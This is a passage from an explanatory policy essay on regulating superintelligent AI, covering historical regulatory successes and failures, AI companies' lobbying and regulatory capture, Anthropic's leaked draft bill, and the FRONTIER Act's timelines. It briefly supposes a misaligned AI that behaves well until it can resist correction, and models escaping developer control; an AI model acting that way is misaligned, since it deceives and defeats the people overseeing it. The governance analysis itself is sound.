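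Substitutes made it much easier to limit CFCs. DuPont accepted the need for limits in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. It was well placed to sell the replacements, and CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. The prospect of regulation also helped create the substitutes, because few customers would have paid more for a replacement while CFCs were cheap and legal.

Cheating was also fairly easy to detect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell soon afterwards. The scientists didn't need anyone's permission because instruments can measure CFCs in the atmosphere thousands of miles from their source, whereas training an AI model leaves no comparable trace in the air.

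### Financial regulation before 2008

US financial regulators had large staffs, wide powers and decades of experience before the 2008 crisis. They had also had successes. Ordinary bank runs, for example, became rare after Congress introduced deposit insurance in 1933. But a growing share of lending moved to more lightly regulated firms outside the traditional banking system.

Regulators also relied on a precise measure of risk that was badly wrong. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses. Under US rules from 2001, a bank generally needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans. It needed only $1.60 for every $100 of securities made from similar loans if a credit rating agency gave the securities its top rating. A loss of 2% would then wipe out the capital behind them. The companies selling the securities paid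 the agencies for the ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

US financial regulators had time to act before the 2008 financial crisis but didn't use it. Congress gave the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, the power to ban abusive mortgage lending in 1994. The Fed adopted broad rules only in July 2008, when the crisis was already under way. Alan Greenspan, its chairman until 2006, told Congress that he had expected lenders to protect their own shareholders and was "in a state of shocked disbelief" that they hadn't. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission estimated that households lost nearly $11 trillion in wealth and about four million families lost their homes. Congress passed its main reform in July 2010.

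The housing boom made the danger hard to see. While house prices rose, borrowers who could not afford their loans could refinance or sell, and the lenders taking the biggest risks often reported high profits. Before most of the losses appeared, an official who wanted to restrain these lenders would have had to argue that a successful industry was dangerous.

### What separated success from failure

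The cases suggest six conditions that help governments control a dangerous industry. The entries below are rough judgements, and the last column describes superintelligence as of December 2026.

| Condition | Aviation | Drugs | Ozone | Finance before 2008 | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Yes | Usually | Yes, with instruments | Only late | Only partly |
| Small accidents to learn from | Many | Many | Few | Some, but misleading | Some, with weaker systems |
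| Few identifiable firms | Yes | Fairly few | Yes | No | Yes, for now |
| Measurable standards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but wrong | Not yet |
| Substitutes | Hardly any | Often | Yes | Yes, safer loans | Partly |
| Time | Decades | Decades | Decades | 14 years, mostly wasted | Perhaps very little |

Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions are essential, but they do show that governments can succeed without some of them. Aviation became safe although nothing else crosses an ocean in a few hours, so substitutes aren't always necessary. The ozone treaty succeeded without a series of small accidents. The Federal Reserve had time to act and still failed, so time is clearly not enough. The clearest difference between the three successes and finance is that regulators in the successes could see the harm and measure the right thing, both of which are hard to do with superintelligence.

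### How superintelligence compares

Optimists rightly point out that few companies build frontier AI. Of the six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026, five develop frontier models and the sixth, Nvidia, supplies most of the chips. The largest AI data centres are also hard to hide, because they can draw about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. A government could therefore find every frontier developer in its country and inspect it, whereas mortgage regulators had to watch thousands of lenders. This advantage may not last as computing gets cheaper and open-weight models spread.

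Harm from AI is harder to observe than harm from a drug, which doesn't act differently because researchers are watching. People did notice the Hugging Face break-in, but a misaligned system might behave well until it was powerful enough to resist correction. Until then it would look like a success and earn money, as risky mortgages did.

Regulators also lack a good standard for AI. For large passenger jets, the usual target is less than about one catastrophic system failure in a billion flight hours. That target didn't prevent the 737 MAX crashes, because Boeing hadn't classified MCAS as critical to safety. AI has no equivalent number that engineers know how to test. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats medicine and aviation as useful but imperfect models, noting that AI capabilities change quickly and that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about medical outcomes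 or airworthiness standards. If a government adopted a convenient measure too early, companies might optimise for it, as banks did with credit ratings.

Less powerful AI can substitute for superintelligence for some purposes, such as selling coding agents or searching for new medicines. But it is much less attractive to anyone who wants a decisive lead over rivals. DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a huge chemical company, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on AI.

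Governments may also have very little time. The ozone treaty came 13 years after the scientific warning and at first required only a partial cut. Governments would have about that long if Erdil's median date of 2040 is right, but hardly any time if the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right.

Pessimists mainly argue that humanity might not recover from the first serious failure of superintelligent AI. Aviation, medicine and finance all became safer partly because people survived their disasters and changed the rules. Suppose that superintelligent AI initially carries a 2% annual risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe, and that regulators halve the risk every decade, as they did in aviation. The chance that the catastrophe eventually happens is still about 26%. Aviation's pace of improvement would be far too slow for superintelligent AI, because more than half of that risk falls in the first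 ten years.

Optimists can reply that governments needn't wait for a catastrophe to learn. Weaker systems fail first, and a regulator could require companies to report those failures, fix the causes and show that the fixes work before training anything more capable. This would copy the staged trials that drug companies use. The approach works only if lessons from weaker systems still apply to stronger ones and regulators act on what they learn. In 2013, batteries on another Boeing plane, the 787, caught fire. Investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had been incomplete and that the FAA had failed to notice, yet the FAA went on to certify the 737 MAX in 2017.

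## Do AI companies bend regulation to their own interests?

AI companies work hard to influence the rules that will apply to them, as most large industries do. It is much less clear how often they succeed, and whether the public loses when they do. Lobbying counts as regulatory capture only if it succeeds at the public's expense.

### Why a small industry can outweigh the public

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises much more easily than a large group whose members each have little. Suppose that weakening a safety rule would save each of five AI companies $2 billion and cost each of 340 million Americans $100. The public would lose $34 billion, over three times what the companies would gain.

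Now suppose that a $50 million lobbying campaign would raise the chance of weakening the rule by five percentage points. The campaign would be worth $100 million to each company, so any one of them would gain by paying for all of it, even if its four rivals paid nothing. An equally effective campaign to defend the rule would be worth $1.7 billion to the public and cost about 15 cents per person. But one person's 15 cents makes no noticeable difference, and people who don't pay get the same protection as those who do. So most people pay nothing, and nobody runs the campaign.

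A catastrophe could kill people rather than cost them $100, but one person still has almost no effect on whether it happens. But higher stakes make it easier for politicians to win support by taking on an industry. The political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed out in 1980 that laws with concentrated costs and widely shared benefits do pass, often when a skilled campaigner uses a scandal or disaster. The 1962 drug law, which followed the thalidomide disaster, fits this pattern.

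The economist George Stigler took the pessimistic view further in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A government can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Politicians need votes and money, and an organised industry can supply both. Voters rarely follow the details of a rule, so a politician loses little by giving an industry a favourable rule in return for its support. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

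One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and fares and had not let a new major airline start since 1938. Aviation, the industry with the best record of safety regulation, therefore also had one of the clearest cases of capture, in the regulation of its routes and fares.

Companies can also capture a regulator without offering it anything. Officials need to understand a product before they can regulate it, and the company that makes it usually understands it best. The company can choose what to disclose, as Boeing did with its simulator test. Officials who used to work in the industry, or hope to, may also come to share its assumptions about which risks are serious. This kind of capture is probably the most important for frontier AI, because the companies can study the newest systems months before anyone else and employ most of the people who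 know how they work.

### Two different accusations

Some people who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture mean that the companies weaken rules that would protect the public. Others mean that the largest companies welcome strict rules because small rivals can't afford to follow them. A $10 million audit costs 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, but 20% for one that takes in $50 million.

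Different evidence would support each accusation.

| | Weakening the rules | Burdening small rivals |
|---|---|---|
| What the company gains | Lower costs and fewer limits | Less competition |
| Evidence for | Drafts get looser after lobbying; regulators lose staff or powers; officials excuse violations | Large companies ask for costly rules and oppose exemptions for small ones; fewer new companies enter afterwards |
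| Evidence against | The company supports strict limits on itself, and still does when they are close to becoming law | The duties apply only to the largest developers, or their cost rises with size |

The two accusations have nearly opposite remedies, so it matters which is right. A government should strengthen a rule that companies have weakened, but narrow or simplify one that shuts out competitors. Both accusations can be true of the same rule. For example, a licence that requires a lot of paperwork but few precautions would keep out start-ups while doing little for safety.

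Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) observe in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* that most writers on AI governance use "regulatory capture" only for the second kind, Stigler's. Academic researchers now use it for both. Wei and colleagues also doubt that some companies and investors are sincere when they accuse others of capture, since the accusation can be a way to avoid regulation.

### What the experts said

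Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy from universities, government and civil society. They sorted the ways companies influence policy into 15 mechanisms. The numbers below show how many interviews each of the six most common mechanisms came up in.

| Route | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Direct engagement | Advocacy (13), procedural obstruction |
| Incentives | Donations and gifts, private threats, the revolving door between industry and government |
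| Information | Agenda-setting (15), information management (9), information overload |
| Shared culture | Status (7), group identity, relationship networks |
| Intermediaries | Academic capture (10), media capture (7), private regulator capture, public relations |

Agenda-setting means steering which problems policymakers discuss and which measurements and standards they treat as normal. Information management means sharing facts selectively. In academic capture, a company influences researchers, for example by funding them, and the researchers then influence officials. Private regulator capture means influencing the outside bodies that audit companies or set their standards.

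The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasizes some goals. This worry is closer to the first accusation than to the second. Their answers also fit the theory that information matters more than bribery.

But a count of 15 out of 17 measures how many experts had noticed a mechanism, not how strongly it affects the law. The sample included nobody from the industry, whose staff might have described the same meetings as useful technical advice. The sample is also from 2024, before AI companies and investors began spending heavily on elections, so experts might rank donations higher today.

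### What the news articles can show

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news reports instead of interviews. They listed 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier research and media reports, then looked for them in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

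They found 249 instances, about two and a half per article. The two most common categories were "narrative capture", mostly claims that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

Journalists often report behaviour that fits the patterns, but these results don't show how common it is in general, because the articles come from moments when governments were negotiating over AI and companies had the most reason to lobby. Some of the 249 instances also aren't attempts to change the law. A company that breaks privacy law may do serious harm, but it hasn't captured the regulator unless it also influences how officials respond.

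It is even harder to show that lobbying changed a law or a politician's view. A politician who repeats a company's claim about innovation may have believed it already, and the claim may be true in some cases. To measure lobbying's effect, researchers would have to compare similar laws, or similar politicians, with more and less exposure to it. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* accepts that it cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power, though it suggests that one hints at the other.

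Successive drafts of a law can help show whether companies influenced it. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had argued to EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system in itself. The European Parliament's later text didn't classify general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. We would expect this sequence if OpenAI's lobbying had worked, but other companies had asked for much the same thing, and some officials may have agreed on the merits. The companies also didn't get everything they wanted, since the final law placed special duties on providers of the most capable models.

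### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

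These are tiny sums for the companies. At $7.5 million a quarter, the three would spend $30 million a year, about 0.002% of OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.4 trillion. They could afford to spend a hundred times as much if they thought it would work.

Election spending is already much larger. AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the November midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of the money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress.

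The money came mainly from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. A campaigner quoted by POGO therefore exaggerated when he said that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

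The two networks' most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's main AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Other politicians might conclude that regulating AI endangers their careers, or that it is now popular, since both candidates campaigned on AI safety.

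Groups focused on AI did badly in the close races of the general election. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists the competitive races that had a result by the following morning. Its overall totals combine AI groups with cryptocurrency groups, which spent far more, so this table includes only the AI groups.

| Race | AI spending | Result for the spender |
|---|---|---|
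| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Lost |
| Alabama District 2 | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Lost in November |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins | Lost |
| North Carolina District 1 | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary | Lost in November |
| North Carolina District 1 | $612,000 against Buckhout | Won |
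| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall | Lost |
| Colorado District 8 | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel in his primary and $600,000 against his opponent, Gabe Evans | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Won |

Stan puts the South Carolina figure at $4.8 million. On either count, roughly $8 million of AI money backed the losing side in these races and about $2.5 million the winning side. Annie Andrews, Graham's opponent, had called Graham "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

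These defeats don't prove that the money had no effect. All seven losing candidates in the table were Republicans in an election where Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and they might have lost by more without the money.

Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Much of the rest went to primaries and safe seats. White explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that a group might support candidates who are going to win anyway to reward their loyalty and improve its own win rate. The main cryptocurrency network won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Legislators who see only the overall win rate may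 fear the network more than they should.

Regulatory capture through campaign money therefore looks less likely than it did before the midterms. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The companies may do better at lobbying over the wording of laws, which gets much less attention from voters.

### The draft bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft is unusually good evidence of what a company asks for in private, and Anthropic has the strongest public record of any AI company of asking for regulation.

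Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

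The word "imminent" could matter more than the numbers. If a model has a 1% chance of escaping control within two years and causing a $100 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $1 trillion, a thousand times the draft's damage threshold. But a judge could reasonably decide that the disaster isn't imminent, because it probably won't happen and may be two years away if it does.

Outside evaluators would examine developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. They would register with the department but certify themselves. A developer could pay its own evaluator if the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

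To block the model, the department would then have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to either the department or the evaluator. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model.

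The draft would also preempt state laws on frontier AI, including those in California, New York and Illinois, though not laws on matters such as child safety. It would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could make the rules stricter.

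Critics objected to how these provisions would work together. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects self-certified evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available", much as rating agencies had reason to please the banks that paid them. Calvin thinks the draft would probably make it harder for a court to block a model than it is under existing law. Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, though he thinks Anthropic's draft is better on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

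Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic would like to become law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that Anthropic would revise the preemption wording so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

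Cimino defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and someone has to guard against its abuse. But he thought the bar shouldn't be so high that the government never uses the power, which he compared to emergency orders against dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz replied that a workplace accident can't permanently remove human control over the future. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it in court afterwards.

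In December, Amodei said his team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document, that the preemption wording was too broad, and that he hadn't read the text. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that he considers the company's position on regulation unchanged.

The draft supports the accusation that companies weaken rules, even against a company that says it wants strict ones. Anthropic could have a motive other than commercial interest. Hashim describes it as a company that "a capricious executive branch" has already targeted, so it might sincerely want courts to protect it. But the draft would give a reckless developer the same protection.

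The bill wasn't a successful case of capture, because it never became law and Anthropic promised changes within days of the leak. But that correction depended on luck, because Politico learned of the bill from three anonymous people and obtained a copy. Without them, the public might not have seen the wording until much later, when it would have been harder to change.

### Are safety rules themselves a form of capture?

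Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft too weak, while David Sacks called it too broad. Sacks is a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026. He thinks the leading companies are using safety to gain an advantage over everyone else.

In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed an approval process that would replace product liability, and thought lawsuits and market pressure already disciplined the companies (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). In October he warned that the draft bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, because it treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as a frontier model (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety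 Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026, which reproduces part of his post).

On 30 November, Sacks returned to the proposed compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. He argued that rich laboratories could absorb the cost of the rules more easily than small developers. The leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

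He has a point about the threshold. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A training run of 10²⁷ operations costs about $1.4 billion. A $1 million audit would add about 7% to the cost of the smaller run and less than 0.1% to that of the larger one. If computing gets cheaper and the threshold stays the same, the law will cover more small companies every year.

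This is a reason to raise the threshold or let regulators update it, not a reason to have no safety rules. Lawmakers could also exempt companies that spend less than a set amount on training, or make large developers pay for small developers' audits. If a large company supported the rules but opposed these changes, that would be good evidence for Sacks's accusation.

The cartel charge is harder to dismiss, because companies that agree to release new models more slowly may be able to charge more for the old ones. Antitrust law exists to prevent agreements of this kind. But for the reasons given in the race model, a company may be unable to slow down alone, and everyone may be better off if a law binds all the companies. A government could reduce the danger of a cartel by setting the limits itself, publishing them, and forbidding the companies to discuss prices or customers.

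Liability can't replace safety rules, because no company could pay for the worst disasters, but a government can use both. From 9 December 2026, the European Union will apply strict product liability to software, in addition to the duties in its AI Act.

A rule can benefit large companies without being regulatory capture. The American aviation industry wanted federal safety standards, and passengers benefited from them too. To show capture, Sacks would need to show that the public would be better off without the rules. His background as a technology investor is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't make it wrong.

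### How far governments can limit capture

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which argues that capture is a matter of degree and that governments can limit it. They think scholars often diagnose it too quickly. To establish capture, someone should say what the public interest requires, show that policy shifted from that towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry sought the shift and plausibly caused it. The Anthropic draft shows intent, but policy hasn't shifted.

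Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where the industry has made the rules worse but they still do more good than harm. Suppose a well-designed law would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 4%, but lobbying weakens it so that it cuts the risk only to 12%. That is weak capture, and the law is still well worth passing. If the weakened law also removed state protections and left the risk at 22%, it would be strong capture, and Congress should reject it. Calvin describes something close to strong capture when he says the draft would make dangerous models harder to stop than they are today.

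Stigler's own example supports the idea that capture can end. Congress abolished most controls on air routes and fares in 1978, over the objections of most major airlines, and later closed the Civil Aeronautics Board. But this took forty years, and a government might not have that long with superintelligence. Weak capture is also more dangerous with superintelligence than in most industries, because a single loophole could lead to a catastrophe.

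Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, paying regulators better, and funding researchers independently of the industry. They also suggest public computing infrastructure and guaranteed access to AI systems for outside researchers. These measures target the companies' influence through information, the route the experts mentioned most. They would be expensive, and the government would still compete with the companies for the same few specialists.

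Lenient auditors may be an easier problem to fix. A government could license evaluators, charge every developer a fee, and assign the evaluators itself, so that no evaluator could win business by being lenient. Experiments in other industries suggest that this can make auditors' reports more accurate.

Birhane and colleagues want a stronger separation between governments and companies, with binding rules for their meetings, and cite the experience of industries such as tobacco. Health officials have little to learn from tobacco companies, so they can largely avoid them. But AI regulators need to talk to developers, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, so making the contact public may be more practical. A rule could require companies to publish any legislative text they give to Congress, such as Anthropic's draft, which became public through a leak.

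The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Campaign Legal Center proposes stricter disclosure of political donations and better enforcement of the rules that keep super PACs independent of candidates. It also proposes overturning the legal framework that allows unlimited election spending, but that would take a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court reversal, and neither is likely soon.

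The politicians who would have to adopt these remedies are the ones the companies are lobbying. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually wins when voters aren't paying attention and often loses when they are. Voters are now paying attention to AI in general, but few will read a clause about who certifies an evaluator. Some governments pay an official to follow such details on the public's behalf. Texas, for example, has an office that represents consumers when the state regulates insurance. Wei and colleagues list public advocates among the possible safeguards for AI. An advocate with technical staff and access to draft rules could object to a bad clause before it became law.

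## Can laws be made fast enough?

Even a law that lobbyists haven't weakened can come too late. Legislators have to notice a problem and agree on an answer, an agency has to write the rules, and companies need time to comply. AI keeps improving during all of these steps, which is known as the pacing problem. Governments can't solve it just by acting earlier.

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a government can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but can't yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

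Collingridge concluded that governments should expect to be wrong and prefer choices that are easy to correct. Superintelligence makes correction harder, because a system that has escaped human control may be impossible to correct. Its dangers are a little easier to foresee than those of cars were. Researchers have warned about losing control of AI for decades, although they could not say which systems would be dangerous or how to test for the danger.

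### Amodei on slow institutions

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes facing this dilemma at Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. He expected AI to become extremely powerful within a few years, but most policymakers saw it as another consumer app. Nobody knew which tests would matter, so a detailed law might have created a lot of paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety practices and report incidents. Legislators could then use that information to write stricter laws.

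Amodei now thinks it is time for stricter laws. He points to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed security experts. He accepts that legislatures are often slow for good reasons, since governments have grave powers. But he says AI could go from a toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the time Congress takes to act. He worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology.

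Waiting for evidence was reasonable if a binding law could follow quickly, but if the law takes another three years, it may come too late to help. Amodei also largely treats the speed of AI development as a given that governments must adapt to, although his own company helps set it. His September essay addresses this better by asking companies to slow down.

### How fast AI is improving

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can finish. It timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and gave AI models the same tasks. For each model, it fitted a curve for the chance of finishing a task that takes a person time *t*:

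P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

The number β describes how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1/2, so the horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, after adding more long tasks to its tests, it put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about five minutes. By February 2026 the best public model had a horizon above ten hours, though METR had so few tasks of that length that its margin of error ran from several hours to several days.

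A model with a ten-hour horizon can't necessarily replace a person for a day. The horizons would be several times shorter if METR required success 80% of the time, and its tasks are tidier than most real work. The horizon also doesn't measure danger. But it is one of the few measures that cover several years on one scale, and METR more recently found that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, which gives no sign of a slowdown.

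### How long AI laws have taken

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when the best models could manage tasks of a few seconds. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and legislators had to add such rules during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models took effect a year later. The Commission could not fine the companies that make these models until August 2026, more than five years after its proposal.

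The EU has also postponed part of the Act. Companies that sell AI for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, had until August 2026 to comply. The technical standards they needed weren't ready, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026, negotiators agreed to move the deadline to December 2027 for most of these uses and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery. The duties on the most capable models kept their dates, so the delay matters less for superintelligence.

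American states have moved faster. California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill in September 2024. A state senator introduced a milder one, SB 53, in January 2025, and it took effect within a year. As Lawfare explains, SB 53 makes large AI companies publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it in December after negotiating changes. Its requirements begin in January 2027. According to Amodei, Illinois followed with SB 315 in early 2026.

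States passed their laws quickly partly because the laws require fairly little. California's law requires disclosure but doesn't let officials stop a dangerous model. Congress has passed neither a disclosure law nor one that would let officials stop a dangerous model. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal made in autumn 2025 to make the most powerful developers submit models for government testing before selling them. A year later, Hawley was still asking colleagues to support it.

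### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July 2026. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Larger companies would have the same duties as smaller ones, plus others, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

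| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a covered model | Publish a report on each new model by the time of its release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo a yearly audit; report risks from internal use |
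| Very large | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a government-licensed verifier to assess its precautions continuously |

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable if the Secretary made a new finding. Unlike Anthropic's leaked draft, the bill would let the Secretary act before going to court, and the company could challenge the order afterwards.

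The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, sets deadlines for most of these duties, so we can estimate how far AI might advance before they apply. Suppose the president signs the bill unchanged a year after its introduction, and the Commerce Department meets its 180-day deadline for writing rules and licenses the first verifier three months later. If the time horizon doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*T*) in *m* months.

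| Date | Step | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Sponsors introduce the bill | 1× | 1× |
| July 2027 | President signs it | 3× | 8× |
| January 2028 | Department's rules are due | 6× | 23× |
| July 2028 | Large developers must have frameworks and auditors | 11× | 64× |
| April 2029 | Very large developers must have verifiers | 26× | 304× |
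| October 2029 | Verifiers' first reports are due | 48× | 861× |

If the best model could finish one-day tasks when the bill was introduced, then on the faster trend models could finish three months' work by the time the first frameworks were due, and more than a year's work by the time the largest companies had to hire verifiers. A trend extended that far ahead is unreliable, but Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, before even the department's rules would be due. If Erdil's median date of 2040 is right, the same timetable would leave more than ten years to spare.

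The emergency power has no such waiting period, and the Secretary could use it before the department had published any testing methods. But there would be no licensed verifiers to warn of danger for the first nine months after the signing, and the largest companies could wait another year before hiring one.

### Should a national law override state laws?

Much of the argument in Congress has been about whether federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and an attempt to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill failed later that year. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, because an executive order can't repeal them.

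In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a set of proposals that CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* describes as a direct follow-up to the order. Under the proposals, states could no longer regulate AI development. This would probably threaten SB 53's safety frameworks more than its incident reports, according to Lawfare. Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework* says states would keep their laws on matters such as child safety, fraud and consumer protection.

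Supporters of preemption argue that companies can't follow fifty sets of rules. According to Moms for Liberty's *White House releases AI policy blueprint for Congress*, Trump said when he signed the December order that getting 50 approvals from 50 states would be "impossible to do". The argument is reasonable for frontier models, which companies sell in every state at once. Three slightly different audits of the same model would cost more than one without making it much safer.

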